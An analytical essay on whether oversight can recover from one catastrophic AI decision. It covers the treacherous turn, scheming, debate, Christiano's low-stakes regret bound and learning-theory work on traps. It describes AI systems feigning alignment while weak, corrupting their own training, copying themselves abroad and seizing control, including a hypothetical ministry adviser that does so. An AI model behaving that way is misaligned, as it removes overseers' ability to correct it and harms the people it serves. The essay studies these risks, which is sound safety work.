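# Can people recover from a single catastrophic decision by an AI system?

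## The premise that people survive a betrayal and can correct it

Most proposals for keeping artificial intelligence safe treat oversight as a repeated process. An AI system does some work, people check the results, often with the help of other AI systems, and when they find a fault they retrain the system, restrict it or switch it off. Aircraft and medicines have become safer in much the same way. This method requires that people can still make corrections after each failure. That is rarely in doubt with aircraft and medicines, or when a chatbot gets a date wrong. But it may not be true when the AI system that fails is capable of taking power from the people who run it.

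In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones by severity. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. One of their examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. Existential risks are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential, whether because of extinction or a permanent loss of power. Grey and Segerie write that in such cases "learning from failure becomes impossible by definition". A single decision by an AI system could cause either kind of harm, and people could recover only from the first.

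### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a failure that challenges the premise more than most. Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on innocent people. Engineers respond with smarter systems, accidents fall, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a new, general AI in a sandbox (a closed environment), find it cooperative, and let it out.

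In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation", forms a singleton (a single agency with no rival able to check it), and begins to reshape the world according to its own values.

The AI need not have planned a betrayal from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, so it does, and everyone is pleased. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If by then it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could disempower all of humanity if it tried, attempts to stop it will fail. Otherwise, it may keep the idea to itself until it has that advantage. The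 definition leaves open whether an AI would wait until nobody could undo the damage, which is a question of strategy.

Later writers often discuss a related idea called "scheming". Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the term for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. His subjective estimate was about a 25% chance that a model would scheme if it was goal-directed, understood its own situation, was somewhat more capable than humans and was trained with the standard methods of the time. He also gave reasons for comfort. Scheming takes extra reasoning that may reduce the model's performance, and it may turn out to be a poor way of gaining power. For recovery, the estimate matters less than his point that schemers pretend to be aligned on the tests people design to reveal their motives. A record of good behaviour is therefore weaker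 evidence than it looks.

### Debate, online training, regret and deference

Debate is a training method for AI systems whose work is too hard for a person to check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a game in which two AI systems see the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but because strong opponents chose it, its outcome is evidence about how the whole tree of arguments would come out. The method depends on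 what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, which they regard as empirical, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For a system that acts in the world, they propose one debate for each action.

The evidence on debate is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment in which debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes got worse. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees for problems whose answers are sufficiently stable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight across four games. Debate did best when the gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system was fixed, but every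 protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Accuracy figures describe how debates usually turn out and don't measure how much harm a single failed debate could cause.

Online training is training that continues on the decisions a system makes while in use. It is meant to deal with the difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets afterwards. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) combine it with debate. They sketch a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developers use debate to judge each of the agent's answers and actions, and retrain it on the verdicts every *k* steps. This *k* is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before training on them can change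 its behaviour. A shorter latency means fewer bad decisions before the correction takes effect, which is good enough only where a few bad decisions can't do much harm.

A system that learns while it acts is usually judged by its regret, which is the total value it loses compared with a reference system that acts well throughout. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a mentor as the reference, meaning a supervisor whom the AI can ask for help. Regret is then the mentor's expected total reward minus the AI's when both start from the same state. Theorists call an algorithm "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret grows like √*T*, the total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 100 units, or 0.01 units per round.

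Deference means letting AI systems do work and make decisions that people can no longer check. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term for handing over virtually all the work of building more capable successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. People might defer on some tasks and keep control of others. Under full deference, they use and trust the AI for everything and have no control left, in the sense that if the AI were egregiously misaligned, "we'd be in trouble". The post describes full deference as probably the best strategy available when time is very short, but more time for safety work as highly preferable. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, is more enthusiastic. It argues that people should hand over most high-stakes decisions because AI systems are likely to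 be more virtuous than people and much better at deciding.

### Round 101

Suppose a ministry consults an AI adviser once a week. Each consultation is a round, meaning one decision or batch of decisions that the system makes before people can next inspect and correct it. For 99 rounds the advice is right, and each round is worth one unit of value. In round 100 the adviser recommends a change to the ministry's computer systems. The change gives the adviser control of the networks, the data centres and the accounts officials use to issue orders, and the adviser uses them against its users.

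An analyst who models a ministry's use of an AI adviser as a repeated process assumes that the officials survive each failure and can correct it. Suppose the adviser fails once in the first hundred rounds. In round 101 of the model, the ministry poses its next question, the officials read the answer, a judge scores it, and the developers retrain the adviser on the mistake. If nothing else goes wrong, the failure rate falls to one in a thousand by round 1,000. But nothing in the first hundred rounds established that the officials would keep their offices, their computers or their lives.

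Some definitions of regret can hide the same step. Suppose every round after the betrayal in round 100 is worth nothing, whatever anyone does. Compared with a reference adviser that starts in round 1 and never betrays its users, the adviser has a regret of 901 units after 1,000 rounds, because it loses one unit in round 100 and one in each of the 900 rounds after it. Some theorists, however, compare the adviser with the reference only in the states the adviser reaches. On that measure, its total regret is 1 unit, because it loses one unit in round 100 and no later choice could have done any better.

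Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. Under the more forgiving definition, an agent that enters Hell counts as a success because all its actions there are equally good.

### Alive, able to correct, able to recover

The statement that people can put things right afterwards conflates three claims, each stronger than the last. Survival means that people are alive after the bad round. Correction means that they can also still correct the system. Recovery adds that the value lost in the round is small, or that people can regain it.

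People can survive a betrayal without being able to correct it. Bostrom's sponsor, with electrodes in his brain, is alive and delighted, but he will never retrain anything. Correction is also possible without recovery. An AI system might help to release a pathogen that kills a billion people, after which its developers shut it down, find the fault and build a better one. The oversight process would work again, but the deaths would be permanent. The claim that a betrayal leaves humanity "intact" requires at least correction, because survival alone would not let the ministry reach round 101. Concluding that the total loss stays small also requires recovery.

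A little notation makes recovery precise. Let V be the value of the best future that people can still bring about from a given state of the world. A bad round is recoverable if

V(before) − V(after) is small relative to V(before).

The premise is that the best future people can still bring about after the round is almost as good as the best one open to them before it. V, the value of that best future, already counts every repair people could make, so a drop in V measures only the damage they can't repair. An attack that wipes a hospital's records may do a lot of harm this year but barely lower V if the hospital has backups. A trap is a state from which no later action can regain most of the lost value, such as when V falls permanently from 100 to 5.

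Small losses can each pass the definition's test and still compound into a large one. If each bad round takes 2% of the remaining V, 35 rounds leave a little under half of the original value. Whether a loss is recoverable also depends on what V counts and over what period. A plague that kills a third of a continent may be recoverable over centuries, which is roughly how Grey and Segerie use the word, but not over the lifetimes of the people it kills.

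For treacherous turns, the most important consequence is that V can fall before anyone sees harm. Suppose the ministry's adviser had already become unstoppable in round 80 but waited until round 100 to strike. Then the best future people could still reach got worse in round 80, while the adviser was giving excellent advice. The betrayal in round 100 took away little that people could still have kept. A test for recoverability therefore has to cover rounds in which no harm is visible.

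### What has to survive a bad round

Whether people can correct a system after a bad round depends on what they still have. At least five things matter.

1. People and institutions. Correction is work, and it takes engineers who understand the system as well as boards, courts or ministries that can order a change and enforce it. A few scattered survivors would satisfy the survival claim and not much else.

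2. The means to notice the damage. Somebody has to find out that the round was bad, and a capable system may work against this. Bostrom describes an AI that malfunctions in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the wreck draw the wrong lesson and put more trust in the next system.

3. Authority over the hardware and the training process. Retraining requires control of the computers the AI runs on and of the process that updates it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* notes that an agent past a certain level of capability can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals; Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that their research agent might disable online training or interfere with the regular resets of its datacentre.

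4. A replacement system that people can trust. Switching off a system that a society depends on is hard without something to put in its place, and a successor from the same developers may share its aims. In one of Bostrom's scenarios the AI is indifferent to its own termination for exactly this reason: it expects the programmers to give the next system similar goals.

5. Enough time. Correction has to arrive before further decisions make the damage permanent. Redwood Research suggests that AI systems about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people, and at that speed a delay of one day gives the AI a month of work.

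An AI system can prevent correction without destroying all five. If people lose control of the hardware, that may be enough, even if many engineers survive and see clearly what happened. But people can sometimes rebuild one of the five from the others. With working institutions, computers they control and a few years to spare, they could train a replacement from scratch or do the work themselves for a while. The harm a round does therefore depends on which combination of the five it removes.

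Authors differ in how openly they state this premise. One of the four key claims in Buhl and colleagues' safety case is that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at its given error rate. They defend the claim for a single, closely confined use and concede that the low-stakes condition behind it probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems. In its post, Redwood Research is frank about what happens if people defer fully to a badly misaligned AI, but then mostly assumes that people have dealt with scheming separately.

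The premise does not appear in the 2018 debate game. Each debate is an independent game. The debaters may carry information from one to the next, but the formal game has no term for the judge's condition, so the judge stays alive and in charge however many debates are played. This simplification is reasonable for the problem Irving and colleagues set themselves, which was how to reward true answers that a person could not have found alone. It is not reasonable when someone applies the result to a world in which a single answer could remove the judge. Plaut and colleagues think the omission extends well beyond debate. They write that nearly all of learning theory "explicitly or implicitly assumes that any error can be recovered ...".

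## A bound on total damage when no single decision matters much

Learning theorists usually assume that a learner can make up for its errors. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, made this an explicit condition in a 2021 post called "Low-stakes alignment". He wanted a part of the alignment problem that researchers could define precisely and work on first, so he chose the case in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. What matters in this case is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. He argued that a system that keeps learning can then do only limited total damage, and he gave a formula for the limit.

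Under this condition, online training is enough to deal with new situations. Developers normally have to anticipate difficult cases before they release a system, but when stakes are low they can let the system get a case wrong and train on the result. After each change in its circumstances, the system does badly for a while and then adapts, and its mistakes in the meantime do little damage. The remaining problem, which Christiano wanted to isolate, is finding an objective that rewards the right decisions.

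### The definition

An AI system makes a sequence of T decisions. It receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and produces an output for each, y[1], y[2], …, y[T]. Christiano defines three more quantities.

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if people step in to make the system output y at step t and the system is aligned at every later step. An aligned system acts as the people it works for would want.
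- ρ, the single-decision stake, is an upper limit on the difference U[t](y) − U[t](y′) between any two outputs. It is the most that one decision can matter.
- k is the latency. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it has to make decision t + k.

He also assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, so that U is meaningful even for outputs the system would almost never choose. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where the O indicates an omitted constant factor.

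*low vs high stakes alignment*, a researcher's notes on the post, calls the definition of U subtle and asks why Christiano doesn't simply measure the harm that each action causes. One advantage of U is that it attributes all the future losses from a decision to that decision. When the ministry's adviser seizes the networks in round 100, U attributes all 901 lost units to that decision, even if the adviser is perfectly aligned from round 101 onwards, so ρ must be at least 901.

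### Adding up the losses

U has another advantage, which is that the losses from separate decisions add up exactly. Let y[t] be the output the system really gives at step t, and y\*[t] the output that an aligned system of similar ability would give in the same situation. An aligned system that made every decision from the start would achieve U[1](y\*[1]). The real system achieves U[T](y[T]), because no steps come after T and the stipulation about later steps has nothing to apply to. Its regret is the difference:

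regret = U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]).

Now compare U[t](y[t]) with U[t+1](y\*[t+1]). In both cases the real system makes decisions 1 to t and an aligned system makes all the rest, so on average they are equal:

U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1]).

The loss from a single decision is U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]). When we add these losses over all T steps, the sum telescopes, because the equality makes the amount subtracted at each step cancel the amount added at the next. Only the first and last amounts remain, and their difference is the regret.

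Suppose a system makes three decisions, and an aligned system would achieve 100. The first decision is poor and lowers the best result an aligned successor could achieve from 100 to 98. The second is as good as an aligned system's, so the figure stays at 98. The third lowers it by 5, and the system finishes with 93. Its regret is 100 − 93 = 7, the sum of the losses from the three decisions (2 + 0 + 5).

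Christiano's post first defines regret as the actual utility minus the aligned utility, which would make it negative whenever the system did worse. This is a sign error, but the sum he then uses has the correct signs, so the argument is unaffected.

Researchers who study imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert, measure the effect of a single decision in nearly the same way. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) calls a problem μ-recoverable if taking any one action and then following the expert changes the expected total cost by at most μ. If we put an aligned system in the expert's place, μ is ρ. The paper also relies on the performance difference lemma, an established result that comes from the same cancellation. A small μ means, in the words of *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024), that no single deviation causes a "car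 crash" from which even the expert couldn't recover for the rest of the episode. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives formulas for how total error depends on whether recovery is possible. Suppose a system errs once in 1,000 steps and runs for 1,000 steps. If the expert needs ten steps to get back on course and the learner can consult it along the way, the total error is on the order of 10. If recovery is impossible, the total error can reach the order of 1,000 under every method.

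But imitation learners usually practise in episodes, so they can start again after a crash. Christiano's system makes a single sequence of decisions with no restart.

### Why the square root of T

Each decision loses at most ρ, so the total loss can't exceed ρT even if the system never learns. Christiano claims that training reduces this to around ρk√T. He has in mind stochastic gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces its loss, with the loss given by U.

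The square root comes from a trade-off in the size of the nudges. Suppose that the possible parameters span a distance D, that the loss never changes faster than a rate G, and that each nudge has size η times the slope. A standard analysis then limits the total regret to

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

Small nudges make the first term large because the system takes a long time to leave a bad starting point, while large nudges make the second term large because each new example moves the system too far. The bound is smallest when η = D/(G√T), which gives DG√T. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that no method has a better worst-case rate for convex losses in general.

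The proof works only if the loss is convex, which means bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads towards the best parameters. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano says he can't easily prove a bound for them, but he argues for one informally. If gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, that should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Anyone proposing a way to align AI must already explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation would provide most of what is needed to establish the bound. He also thought that the experiments he knew of fitted the theory, and said he would change his mind if new ones did not.

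Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) prove part of this without convexity in *Online Non-Convex Learning*. They obtain the √T rate for a method that adds random noise to the past losses and then picks the parameters that do best on the total. They assume a subroutine that can find nearly the best parameters, which they consider reasonable because simple methods seem to do this for deep networks in practice. The method needs randomness, since they also prove that no deterministic method can make the average regret vanish. Their bound contains a factor of d^(3/2), where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that factor is about 30 trillion, and over a million decisions the bound would be too large to be informative. They mention a version that replaces d with an effective dimension, which may be far smaller, but the theorem still doesn't give a useful number for a large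 language model.

The choice of reference raises a further difficulty. Regret bounds normally compare a learner with one fixed alternative, whereas Christiano's aligned model changes as the real model becomes more capable. He thought that similar methods would cover a changing reference, and that comparing with the most competent aligned model at the end of training would work just as well. Li and Zhang give some reason for caution about the changing reference. Within their framework, and under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm achieves sublinear regret against a reference that may change every round. They also construct cases in which, even against a fixed reference, a learner has regret proportional to the number of rounds if it must always choose from the same set of policies as the reference. They avoid this by letting the learner mix policies.

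Finally, nobody can compute U, because the best decision may depend on facts that people learn only years later. Christiano therefore aims only for the system to do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Suppose the total value at stake is 1 and the system makes a million decisions, so √T is 1,000. Ignoring constants, the bound is as follows.

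| ρ | k | Most damage before retraining (ρk) | Christiano's bound (ρk√T) | Convex bound with delay (ρ√(kT)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 10 | everything | 10,000 | 3,000 |

With ρ = 0.00001 and k = 10, the system loses at most a tenth of the total value, which is a useful bound. If one decision can matter a hundred times more, the bound rises to 10, which is uninformative because the total value is only 1. The same happens if ρ stays at 0.00001 but developers need 1,000 decisions' notice to retrain. Christiano describes the bound as meaningful when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake. In both cases where the bound fails, ρk is 1% of the total. With a million decisions, the bound multiplies ρk by 1,000, so ρk has to be well below 0.1% of the total.

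The last column comes from work on delayed feedback. For convex losses, Qiu and colleagues give a regret bound of roughly √(T + total delay), which is about √(kT) for a constant latency k. An older method they describe shows why the delay adds so little regret. It runs k copies of the learner in turn, so that each has its feedback before its next turn. Each copy makes T/k decisions with a regret of about √(T/k), so the total for k copies is about √(kT). Slow retraining is therefore less damaging than Christiano's formula implies, at least in the convex case. With k = 1,000, the bound is about 0.3 instead of 10.

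Christiano points out that the gap grows more slowly than T, so it becomes small if people use the system for long enough. That works when each decision becomes a smaller share of the total value at stake as the number of decisions grows. If T rises a hundredfold to 100 million and ρ falls a hundredfold to 0.0000001, the bound for k = 10 drops from 0.1 to 0.01. It doesn't work when one decision can lose everything, because ρ is then 1 however many decisions there are, and using the system for longer only gives it more chances to do so. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore sets a stricter target for such problems, a total regret that itself tends to zero.

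Even an informative bound doesn't determine when the losses will occur. A total of 0.1 allows 10,000 mistakes of the worst possible kind, and all of them could follow 900,000 good decisions. A commenter made this objection in a discussion of how Christiano meant to use such bounds, pointing out that if the regret so far is 1,000 below the limit, the system could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding it. Christiano agreed, but replied that he only needed good average performance over a long sequence. That answer is sufficient when the stakes are small. But the bound doesn't make a long record of good behaviour a reason to trust the next decision, and a treacherous turn comes after such a record.

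### How the damage and the repair enter separately

The bound accounts for people's ability to recover from a bad decision in two ways. The term ρ reflects the size of the damage, and k has a value only if developers can still retrain.

The case of an adviser that becomes unstoppable in round 80 and strikes in round 100 shows why both are necessary. Suppose that in round 80 it copies the passwords that control its own training. V, the value of the best future people can still bring about, collapses in that round. U hardly changes, because it is calculated as if the adviser were aligned from round 81 onwards, and an aligned adviser would hand the passwords back. By the measure that defines ρ, the decision that ended human control did almost no damage. But developers can no longer train on the data from round 80 before round 90 or any later round, so no finite k fits. If we set k equal to T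 to reflect this, the bound is larger than ρT, the amount the system could lose without learning anything.

Christiano's explanations fit this reading. He says low stakes require that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources, so that fine-tuning changes their behaviour before anything irreversible happens. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in his *Alignment Newsletter*, told him that the setting excludes an AI that takes over its own training. Christiano replied that he saw this as a plausible empirical assumption about some real problems, where nothing can in fact tamper with the reward. In another discussion, he described the harder case as a model that fails by deciding to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it.

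This reading needs a qualification, because U can reflect a loss of control to some other system, though not to the system under training. Suppose the adviser also sends a copy of itself to servers abroad in round 80. Making the ministry's adviser aligned does not obviously make the copy aligned, and if the copy goes on to do harm that the ministry's adviser can't prevent, U falls in round 80. Even when control is lost to the system under training, ρ would jump if the adviser struck in one decisive move. But if it took over in a thousand small moves, each of which an aligned system could reverse, ρ would stay small throughout. The result would still be permanent, because there would never be an aligned system in place to reverse them. Evidence that single decisions do little damage is therefore not evidence that developers will keep the ability to retrain, and anyone who relies on the bound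 needs evidence of both, as Buhl and colleagues do in their debate safety case.

Christiano offered the condition as a subproblem, not as a description of the world. He split alignment roughly into low stakes and the handling of catastrophes, and began with low stakes because he knew how to define it. Shah wrote in his summary that the assumption is not expected to be true in practice and that the hope is for a solution that also helps with the hard version. He liked the assumption because it is about the system's surroundings, and researchers can't exploit that as easily as an assumption about the system itself. Christiano conceded that some room for cheating remains, since U depends partly on the training procedure. One later reviewer of the post thought that existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem, though without anything close to a formal proof.

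### When one decision changes what the next is worth

The strongest objection to dividing AI behaviour into small decisions is that decisions interact. In a discussion of Christiano's related work on avoiding catastrophes, a commenter pointed out that the importance of a decision can depend on the ones before it. In a computer program, for example, one wrong character matters a great deal if everything before it is correct, but not at all if the program is already broken. The commenter also doubted that splitting a large task into small decisions makes it safe. Voting among many copies of a system protects against independent errors, but copies of the same model are more likely to go wrong together.

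*low vs high stakes alignment* describes a more worrying version, in which a catastrophe happens once 100 preconditions are all met, though meeting any one of them is harmless. The writer isn't sure whether this counts as low stakes, high stakes or something else.

Under Christiano's definition, the first 99 steps lose nothing, because U is calculated as if an aligned system takes over, and that system would never complete the set. The 100th step loses everything, so ρ is 1 and the stakes are high. In the broken program, the loss comes at the start instead. An aligned system would have finished the program correctly, so the first wrong character destroys its entire value and the later ones lose nothing more. In both examples the losses still add up to the right total. But interaction between decisions can keep ρ from being small, because ρ has to cover every situation the system might bring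 about, including the one in which 99 preconditions already hold. An engineer who measures the stakes only in ordinary operation, with none of the preconditions in place, will greatly underestimate them.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) studies a more general form of this problem, in which a learner's surroundings react to its past choices. Ordinary regret loses much of its meaning here, because a learner can keep its regret low by making the alternatives look bad instead of choosing well. A stricter measure, policy regret, compares the learner with what would have happened if it had acted differently all along. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret in general when it observes only the results of its own choices. If the surroundings react only to a limited number of recent choices, weaker guarantees are possible, such as policy regret that grows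 as T^(2/3) for a choice among a fixed number of options. For a million decisions, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

Because U includes everything that follows from a decision, Christiano's telescoping sum already compares the real system with one that was aligned from the start. But somebody has to estimate U, and in his reply to the commenter, Christiano left that to the overseer, the person or system that scores the decisions. He gave the example of a prize for getting three things right. A system that currently gets none of them right gains nothing by improving on one, so it may never start improving. The overseer can deal with this by penalising the first mistake based on how much a fully trained system would lose by making it. Christiano added that any decision-maker faces such difficulties, so they count against his approach only if an unaligned rival would handle them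 better.

The reply works for the prize but not for the 100 preconditions. If the overseer scores each step by what a well-trained system would do next, meeting the first 99 looks harmless, because such a system would never meet the 100th. To penalise those steps, the overseer would have to score them by what the actual, possibly treacherous system is likely to do next, which means suspecting it before it has done any harm.

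### Harm through many small steps

Christiano also thinks that disaster is possible even when ρ is small. He imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change to infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If people there couldn't understand what an AI system was doing, it could still do enormous harm through a thousand small steps, none of which they could recognise as bad. Shah's summary makes the same point using the example of a bureaucracy that slows everything down, but in which nobody understands the AI's plans.

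This is compatible with the bound because the bound assumes that training rewards decisions that are actually good. If people score harmful decisions as harmless, retraining reinforces them, and the only limit left is ρT. With ρ = 0.00001, a system needs 100,000 bad decisions to lose everything, a tenth of the million in the example. Low stakes give people time, since no sudden move can end the process, and many chances to notice that things are getting worse. But retraining every ten decisions doesn't help until somebody notices, and by then few steps may remain.

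## What learning theory says when mistakes cannot be undone

Christiano's bound applies to settings where no single decision matters much. When one decision can ruin everything, a learner can't find out which decisions are safe by trial and error, which is how most algorithms with formal guarantees learn. Kosoy (2019) writes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most approaches with guarantees in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes in training. Accepting fatal mistakes makes sense when the learner can restart after each one, but not when a ministry could permanently lose control of its AI adviser.

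### When an agent can always find its way back

Theorists usually model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. In each round, the process is in some state and the agent chooses an action. Together, these determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what happened earlier. For the ministry, the state would include who controls the networks, and the actions would be the adviser's recommendations.

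A process is communicating if an agent can reach any state from any other. Its diameter D is the expected number of rounds the fastest route takes between the two states that are hardest to travel between. A mistake can lose the agent more reward when D is large, because the agent may need that many rounds to get back. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a result that no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret below the order of √(DSAT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of rounds. The regret bound for UCRL2, a well-known algorithm for communicating processes, also grows with D.

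For a process with 10 states, 5 actions and a diameter of 20, √(DSAT) over a million rounds is about 32,000, or 0.03 units per round. With a diameter of 2,000, it is about 0.3 units per round. If the process also includes a state in which the adviser controls the networks and nobody can remove it, no route leads out of that state. D is then infinite, so a guarantee that grows with D sets no finite limit.

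The diameter D is a crude measure of danger, though. If the ministry shreds a spare copy of a file, it can never return to the state in which it had both copies, so D is infinite even though nothing of value is lost. Recovery may also be too slow to help even when D is finite, for example if it takes a thousand years.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) criticize the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. Many simplifying assumptions do little harm when they are slightly false. For instance, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often works almost as well with another. But an algorithm that relies on being able to return from every state may fail catastrophically when it can't, because its designers left catastrophic failure out of the problem.

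### Regaining the value without returning to the state

Leike and colleagues use a condition based on value, which handles the shredded file correctly. Let V\* be the value of the best future still open to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards discounted. Suppose one agent follows the best policy for t − 1 rounds while another follows some policy π. The environment is recoverable if

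sup over π of | E[V\* after the best policy] − E[V\* after π] | → 0 as t → ∞.

The supremum corresponds to the worst policy, so the condition requires that an agent can behave as badly as possible for t − 1 rounds, switch to the best policy, and still obtain almost everything that was available to an agent that behaved well throughout. Shredding a spare copy is compatible with this condition, but losing the networks permanently is not.

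The same accident can count as recoverable or not depending on how far ahead the agent looks, which is set by how it discounts the future. If it values each round at 99% of the one before, 99% of its concern always falls within the next 460 rounds or so, and a repair that takes 1,000 rounds always counts as a nearly total loss. Some discount schedules instead make the agent more patient over time. If its lookahead at round t grows with √t, a 1,000-round repair eventually takes up only a small part of it. Every communicating process with finitely many states is recoverable when the lookahead grows, even if the agent sees the state only partially, but such processes generally fail the recoverability condition when the lookahead is fixed.

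Leike and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, if the environment is recoverable, the discounting is well behaved, and the agent's expected performance approaches the best available from wherever it is. Thompson sampling, for example, meets the third condition. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. The theorem gives no rate, so it puts no bound on how long the agent will take to perform well. Without recoverability, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T, because the agent may fall into a trap early and lose value in every later round.

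### Agents that have to try everything

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best available from its current position. This standard is forgiving, because an agent stuck in a trap can still meet it. Leike and colleagues point out a worse problem, that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a high reward.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter turned this remark into a theorem about agents that are guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. If the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning a course of action that earns close to the maximum reward forever, then such an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

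The proof begins with any routine of a fixed length, such as pressing a certain sequence of buttons. Suppose the agent has tried it ten times without success and then gives up for good. In some computable environment consistent with everything the agent has seen, an eleventh attempt would bring maximum reward forever. An agent that gives up falls short in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore try the routine infinitely many times. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving m attempts is at most 0.99^m, which tends to zero as m grows.

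The agent avoids destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent that cannot access anything dangerous has lost most of its abilities. Their theorem also applies to any other event that would appear in the agent's history of actions and observations. If locking out its supervisors is such an event, the agent will eventually either lock them out or lose the opportunity to do so.

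One of the three wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. A reasonable agent has to accept such doubts. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward given its initial beliefs, may decide that exploring further isn't worth the risk, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Its safety then depends on those beliefs, and Leike and colleagues note that sufficiently bad ones can lead such an agent to follow almost any bad policy.

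Practical AI systems don't have guarantees this strong, so the theorem doesn't predict how they will behave. But it does mean that researchers can't make exploration safe just by proving that an agent will learn to act optimally everywhere.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. They prove that it hands over control less and less often, and that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points in every later round. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and scored higher on average than either the mentor or three agents that explored for themselves.

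But the guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from Mentee's current position, so it holds even if Mentee falls into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter claim only that the exploration is safe, and acknowledge that Mentee might destroy itself when acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

### Adding payoffs and multiplying survival chances

Suppose an adviser has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, given that none has happened yet. People come through only if every round goes well, so the chances multiply. The chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, and the chance of getting through 10,000 is about 0.005%. Adding the chances up like ordinary payoffs would hide this risk, because the adviser would score 999 out of 1,000 after 1,000 rounds and 9,990 out of 10,000 after 10,000.

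An adviser that improves with experience may do no better. Suppose its risk of causing a catastrophe in round t is 1/(t + 99), which starts at 1% and falls to about 0.01% by round 10,000. The risks over those rounds add up to 4.6, and their average tends to zero, so this is a no-regret learner on the additive measure. Yet the chance of getting through all 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe is 99/10,099, or just under 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the rounds continue. If the risk is 1/(t + 99)² instead, the chance of survival never drops below 99%. People are likely to survive only if the total risk stays small, even when the average risk tends to zero.

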